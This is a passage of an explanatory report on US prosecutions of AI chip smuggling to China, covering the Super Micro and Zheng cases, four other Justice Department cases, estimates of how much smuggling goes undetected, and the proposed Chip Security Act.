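All three charges are for conspiracy, which is an agreement to commit a crime. ECRA forbids breaking the export rules, and also attempting or conspiring to break them. The general conspiracy law also requires at least one conspirator to have taken a step towards carrying out the plan, but the plan doesn't have to succeed.

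That is how prosecutors could charge Zheng, Kelly and English even though nothing was shipped. In October 2023 English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a Californian company, supposedly for a buyer in Thailand. 600 of the servers contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. English signed a certificate stating that the servers weren't going to China, and in January 2024 paid more than $20 million towards the order. If the three had agreed to send the servers to China, the order and the payment were steps towards carrying out that agreement.

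The sellers' own checks stopped the deal. When English asked the server company to add Zheng and Kelly to an email discussion, the company noticed that Zheng's business was in China and found it "odd" that the email included nobody from the Thai buyer. In February the chipmaker tried to verify the end user in Thailand but couldn't. The server company put the order on hold and returned the money, according to CRN. In April English tried to order another 500 servers for a different Thai company, and that deal failed too.

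Nvidia told CRN that the complaint showed its checks worked well. They did work in this case, but if the server company is Super Micro, as CRN says is probable, the same company that turned away English's order also sold about $2.5 billion worth of servers to Company-1. Part of the difference may be that Company-1 allegedly had help from inside, including from a board member, who is harder for a compliance officer to refuse than a stranger. According to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*, prosecutors accuse the defendants of drafting false answers to the compliance team's questions and pressing its members to approve shipments.

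Super Micro has faced both criminal and BIS administrative cases before. In 2006 it pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran and paid a $150,000 criminal fine. It also paid BIS $125,400 to settle a parallel case over goods that had passed through Dubai. BIS had alleged that a sales director knew of the embargo or "had reason to know", which is easier to prove than a wilful crime.

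### Arrest and seizure

Investigators often keep the charges secret until they are ready to make arrests. Prosecutors filed the Super Micro indictment under seal on 17 March 2026. Two days later, agents arrested Liaw and Sun in California, and the court made the indictment public while Chang was still at large.

In the Zheng case, Customs and Border Protection and HSI officers stopped Kelly at Newark airport on 13 February 2026, after a flight from Rome, and took Kelly's phone and laptop. The phone contained a WhatsApp group called "GPU Partnership", where many of the incriminating messages had appeared. Agents arrested Zheng more than five weeks later, on 22 March, and Kelly and English surrendered three days after that.

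This was two years after the anonymous tip. The emails from the tipster had already connected Zheng to the order, but the phone showed what the three were saying to each other. The defence could challenge the search, because federal judges disagree about whether officers need a warrant to search a phone at the border.

Agents also have to decide when to take the goods. If they wait, they may learn who is behind the purchase, but they risk losing the chips. In the New Jersey investigation, BIS moved the chips to another warehouse and let the owners believe that the undercover agent had stolen them. Someone in the network offered $1 million to get them back, and Yuan allegedly helped arrange for inspectors to check the goods before the payment. When trucks arrived to collect the goods the next day, BIS formally detained the hardware, which was worth about $30 million.

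After the detention, BIS asked for documents, and Yuan and the others allegedly discussed what false story to tell. One proposal was to present Yuan's company as the customer, but Yuan pointed out that the dates on the paperwork wouldn't match. If prosecutors can prove this, it will help them rule out an innocent mistake.

### Plea or trial

Once a suspect is in custody, prosecutors take over, though agents may still collect evidence and testify. Liaw and Sun pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026. Judge Edgardo Ramos set a trial date of 2 November, and Liaw was free on a $5 million bond, according to Tom's Hardware.

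Sun changed course on 8 October and pleaded guilty to four counts. They covered conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The obstruction count wasn't among the charges announced in March. Prosecutors still have to prove their case against Liaw.

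Sun has a deal with prosecutors and will be sentenced in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Such deals sometimes require a defendant to testify against the others, and Sun could tell a jury whether Liaw knew about the dummy servers. Sentencing Sun after Liaw's trial would fit such a requirement, but it doesn't prove that Sun's deal includes one.

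Liaw's trial has moved to March 2027. On 10 June his lawyer told the court that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena and that its response could produce documents useful to the defence (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). The Manhattan prosecutors sent the subpoena, seeking documents about Liaw and others named in the indictment (Fortune, 2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, has also subpoenaed Super Micro.

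A subpoena is a demand for evidence, and Super Micro isn't a defendant. In *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (2026), its chief executive called the company a victim of schemes that had deceived both its compliance team and federal authorities. In August the company said its current senior leaders hadn't known about the scheme. It also disclosed that it had dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company policy or its code of conduct.

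### Where cases fail

Many of the people who arrange these deals are abroad. Chang, a Taiwanese citizen, was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges and still hadn't appeared in court by October. The March indictment didn't charge any of Company-1's executives or the broker who allegedly helped Sun with the dummy servers. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so it has little prospect of bringing the buyers in China to trial. Other governments can bring their own cases. Taiwan charged nine people over AI server exports in August 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Taiwan Charges 9 Over Illegal AI Server Exports to China* (2026).

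Evidence can also be abroad, as with Company-1's warehouses in Southeast Asia. The Justice Department's Office of International Affairs, which handles requests to foreign governments, helped with the Super Micro case. Suspects also use encrypted messaging apps, so investigators may need someone's phone or a cooperating witness to read their messages. In the Zheng case, investigators got the phone because Kelly flew into the United States.

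Cases against middlemen can also fail because the middlemen may not have known what they were shipping. Employees of the New York shipping company told agents that they had exported "adapters" on instructions from someone in Hong Kong, and they may have believed that description. A smuggling network can divide the work so that the people American police can reach know the least about where the goods are going.

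A conviction won't bring back chips that have already left the country. The servers in the $510 million estimate allegedly went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025, about ten months before the arrests. Neither announcement of the charges mentions recovering any of them. In New Jersey, by contrast, the pallets were still in the warehouse when agents heard about them.

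## Results of the AI chip cases and the limits of enforcement

The New Jersey pallets were part of Operation Gatekeeper. Not counting the Super Micro and Zheng cases, it was one of four large AI chip cases that the Justice Department announced between August 2025 and October 2026. Agents stopped some shipments in these four cases, but many of the chips had allegedly left the country long before the first arrest.

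| Case | Chips | Alleged value | Route | Agencies | Seized | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, August 2025 | About 1,600 H100s, by an outside estimate | Tens of millions of dollars | Singapore and Malaysia | BIS, FBI | No chips reported | Two people charged |
| Tampa, November 2025 | 400 A100s exported; H100 supercomputers and 50 H200s stopped | No total given; $3.89 million came from China | Malaysia and Thailand | HSI, DCIS, BIS | 50 H200s, which prosecutors want forfeited | Four people charged |
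| Operation Gatekeeper, December 2025 | H100s and H200s | At least $160 million | US warehouses to China and Hong Kong, under false labels | BIS, HSI, FBI | Over $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash | One person and one company pleaded guilty; two people charged |
| Greg Lui, October 2026 | Servers with American-made GPUs | Over $300 million | Malaysia and Singapore | FBI, DCIS, BIS | None reported | One person charged |

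### The four cases

ALX Solutions was a small company near Los Angeles. The Justice Department alleges in *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* that Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both 28, exported AI chips to China. Each faces a charge under ECRA.

In the Tampa case, prosecutors allege that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li bought chips through a front company called Janford Realtor, which never did any real estate business. Brian Raymond, who had an electronics company in Alabama, allegedly supplied them. The fourth defendant, Jing Chen, was in Florida on a student visa. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes four shipments. Two took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025, and law enforcement stopped the other two, which were of ten supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate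 H200s. The department credited HSI, DCIS and BIS with the investigation and didn't mention the FBI, so other agencies can evidently build a chip case without the bureau.

Gatekeeper is the only one of the four cases with known guilty pleas. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million in chips over about eight months. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the scheme. The other two defendants are Benlin Yuan, the Virginia executive, and Fanyue Gong, a New York business owner whose workers allegedly put the "Sandkyan" labels on the chips.

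The FBI's New York and Washington field offices worked on the Gatekeeper investigation with BIS and HSI agents in Dallas. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison and was due to be sentenced on 18 February 2026, but no report of the sentence seems to have appeared.

The FBI has claimed the most credit in the Lui case. On 1 October 2026, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer, a Californian server dealer. Officials from DCIS and BIS also commented on the arrest, but Roman Rozhavsky, the FBI's counterintelligence chief, spoke of "the FBI's investigation". He said it revealed that Lui allegedly "sold the Chinese government" hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026).

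The indictment seems less specific about the customer. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes one transaction in which Lui allegedly bought 27 servers for about $7.6 million and shipped them to Malaysia. One of his alleged co-conspirators afterwards told an official there that they had gone to a buyer based in China, which could be a government agency or a private company.

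The claim goes further than the reported allegations, though the FBI may have evidence that it hasn't made public. The Ding case showed how hard it can be to prove a link to the Chinese state. Prosecutors don't need to prove that the Chinese government was the buyer in Lui's case, because the charges are conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money.

The Lui announcement says the chips are used for "Super Intelligence (SI)", whereas the Tampa and Gatekeeper announcements said artificial intelligence. The administration appears to have changed its vocabulary. A White House spokesperson also used "SI" in December when talking about Nvidia's chips. The new term doesn't refer to a new kind of chip or legal category.

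### How much smuggling the cases stop

The $50 million seized in Gatekeeper and the $160 million in exports measure different things, so dividing one by the other doesn't show what share of the exports was seized. The seizures come from the whole investigation and include cash and probably the $30 million worth of hardware in New Jersey. The $160 million covers what Hsu and others exported or tried to export, and some of those attempts may have failed.

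The most detailed recent estimate of how much smuggling goes uncaught is *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. Its median estimate is that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100 chips into China, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI combined two calculations. One started from public allegations about chips diverted from the legal supply chain. Epoch reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling, assuming that between 10% and 80% of diversion is detected, with 25% as the middle value. This gave a median of about 530,000.

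The other calculation started from the black market inside China. The researchers multiplied the probable number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added chips that buyers import without a dealer. The median estimate was about 700,000 chips. The final range is so wide because both calculations depend heavily on guesses about things people are trying to hide.

Other estimates are broadly similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, put the number at about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. As part of that work, CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' stock figures implied around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS thought the data was probably unreliable. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

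This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three estimates could share the same mistakes. The ChinaTalk estimate builds on the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

Trade records offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is large enough to take seriously and is consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips, but it doesn't prove smuggling, since two countries can record the same trade differently.

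Most of the prosecutions are small compared with these numbers. Epoch AI's case list puts ALX, Tampa and Gatekeeper at a combined 3,500 or so H100-equivalents, roughly 0.5% of its median estimate. The Lui case came later. At the price of the 27 servers, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers. If each held eight H100s, a common design, they would contain about 8,500 chips, or a little over 1% of the median.

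The Super Micro case is much larger and would account for about 141,000 H100-equivalents if every server that Company-1 bought went to China. Epoch AI assumes that at least half did. On those figures, Super Micro and the three smaller cases on the list make up 11% to 22% of the median estimate, nearly all of it from Super Micro.

Those percentages describe smuggling that investigators discovered, usually after the chips had gone. Investigators physically stopped far less of it. Two other cases on Epoch AI's list imply a price of about $25,000 per H100. Even if the entire $50 million from Gatekeeper had been H100s, that would be 2,000 chips at that price, or 0.3% of the median.

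### Arrests after the chips have gone

The obvious criticism is that prosecutions come too late. Lui's alleged exports took place in 2023 and 2024, but the arrest came in October 2026. By then Nvidia had released a newer generation of chips, and whoever received the servers had probably been using them for two years.

The Justice Department argues that prosecutions break up smuggling networks and punish the people who run them. When prosecutors announced the Tampa charges, John Eisenberg, who heads the National Security Division, said it was "committed to disrupting these kinds of black markets". Even a late arrest can close a route that smugglers would have used again. In Tampa, investigators missed two shipments but stopped the next two. Epoch AI thinks the recent cases may have reduced the flow of chips.

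It is harder to tell whether the cases deter anyone else. The profits are large, and dealers inside China aren't breaking Chinese law by selling the chips. One broker on Epoch AI's list reportedly resold about $50 million worth of chips for $103 million. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents.

That increase doesn't show that prosecutions fail to deter smugglers. In April 2025 the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, which gave Chinese companies another reason to buy from smugglers. Most of the prosecutions also came in the second half of 2025 or later, too late to affect much of the period, so figures for 2026 will be a better test of whether they deter smuggling.

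### Whether sellers check their customers

Agents can't inspect every shipment, so enforcement depends on sellers knowing who their customers are. The day after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges, the Washington think tank FDD published *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), which argued that companies couldn't be relied on to do this themselves.

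Nvidia points to the Zheng case, telling The Daily Signal that the would-be smugglers failed its checks "despite several efforts". Sellers in that case blocked an order worth more than three times what the government seized in Gatekeeper. But Nvidia usually sells to server makers or cloud companies and has limited knowledge of what happens after the sale.

The biggest problem has been Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI cites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China or been in storage. The Justice Department is investigating.

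Megaspeed was also one reason that the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 3 December 2026.

At the hearing, Huang acknowledged for the first time that people had smuggled Nvidia's advanced chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules, and he blamed buyers further down the supply chain, "our customers' customers' customer".

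Huang also said that Nvidia had tried to inspect Megaspeed's equipment but came to suspect that Megaspeed was hiding some of it, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia's top lawyer then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Huang said Nvidia hadn't found proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still looking.

A Justice Department official said the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). This fits Huang's account, but it doesn't show how carefully Nvidia checked its customers, because a company can sell to a smuggler without committing a crime if it doesn't know what the customer is planning.

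In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, over AI server exports to China. The charges are allegations against individuals, and Nvidia's own checks could have been well designed. But if the charges are true, the smugglers had help from inside Nvidia, as they allegedly did at Super Micro.

### Legal ways to get the same computing power

Some critics doubt the security argument because the government now permits some sales that it once described as dangerous. When prosecutors announced Gatekeeper in December 2025, Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, called H100s and H200s "the building blocks of AI superiority". That month, President Trump decided to allow some H200 sales to China. A defence lawyer could reasonably ask why a client should spend years in prison for exporting a chip that the government was willing to license.

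The government can reply that a licence lets it choose the buyer and set conditions, while a smuggler may sell to the Chinese military. The White House also says the most advanced chips remain off limits. Huang argued at the hearing that American companies should be able to sell older generations of chips abroad when the government permits it. Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, called that position "totally unacceptable".

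The policy change doesn't make earlier smuggling legal, but it could make juries and judges less sympathetic to the prosecution. So far, it has done little to replace the black market. Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

Chinese companies can also use chips that stay outside China. Buying them is difficult, since a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence even for a data centre in Malaysia, but a buyer can hide its parent. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that studies illicit networks, found that Megaspeed had an opaque ownership structure with possible ties to China.

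Renting advanced chips is much easier than smuggling them. A Chinese company can generally rent time on them in a foreign data centre without breaking US export rules, provided it isn't under sanctions and doesn't use them for a forbidden purpose. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates exclude this computing power. If a Chinese developer can train the same model on rented chips in Singapore, stopping a shipment to Shenzhen may only make the work less convenient.

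Renting still leaves the United States with some control, because the chips remain in a country where inspectors may be able to visit them, and a cloud company can cut off a customer. But this does little to reassure people who want to slow China's AI development. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the committee, opened the hearing by listing remote access alongside smuggling as a way of evading the controls. The FBI can't do much about remote access unless Congress or BIS changes the rules.

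### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon pass three export control bills as part of the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. Scott agreed to add them on 3 December, after House and Senate leaders had already agreed. As of 4 December, Congress still had to publish and pass the final text. In 2025 Nvidia successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure from the defence bill.

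One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It also targets Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. Another, the MATCH Act, concerns chipmaking equipment.

The Chip Security Act would matter most to investigators. It would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 would give Commerce a year to introduce the requirement. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text, which lets Commerce choose between security features in the chip's hardware or software and physical measures such as "periodic on-site audits".

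Location tracking could show that a server supposed to be in Malaysia had been moved. Investigators might then learn of a diversion within days, without waiting for an informant or an anonymous email. They would also have evidence of where the chips went and when, which is often hard to get from abroad.

Audits would add much less. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, points out that the bill doesn't require inspections to be random, so a company could prepare for them. The alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case support this objection.

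Tracking chips appears to be technically possible. Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster that it was, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised by Newsroom America, though the chip industry opposed the bill. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits. Huang told the Senate that not every customer or country would accept it.

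Even reliable tracking could show only that a server had gone from Malaysia to Shenzhen, not whether the distributor in California knew it would go there. Prosecutors would still need messages, payment records or a witness to show that.
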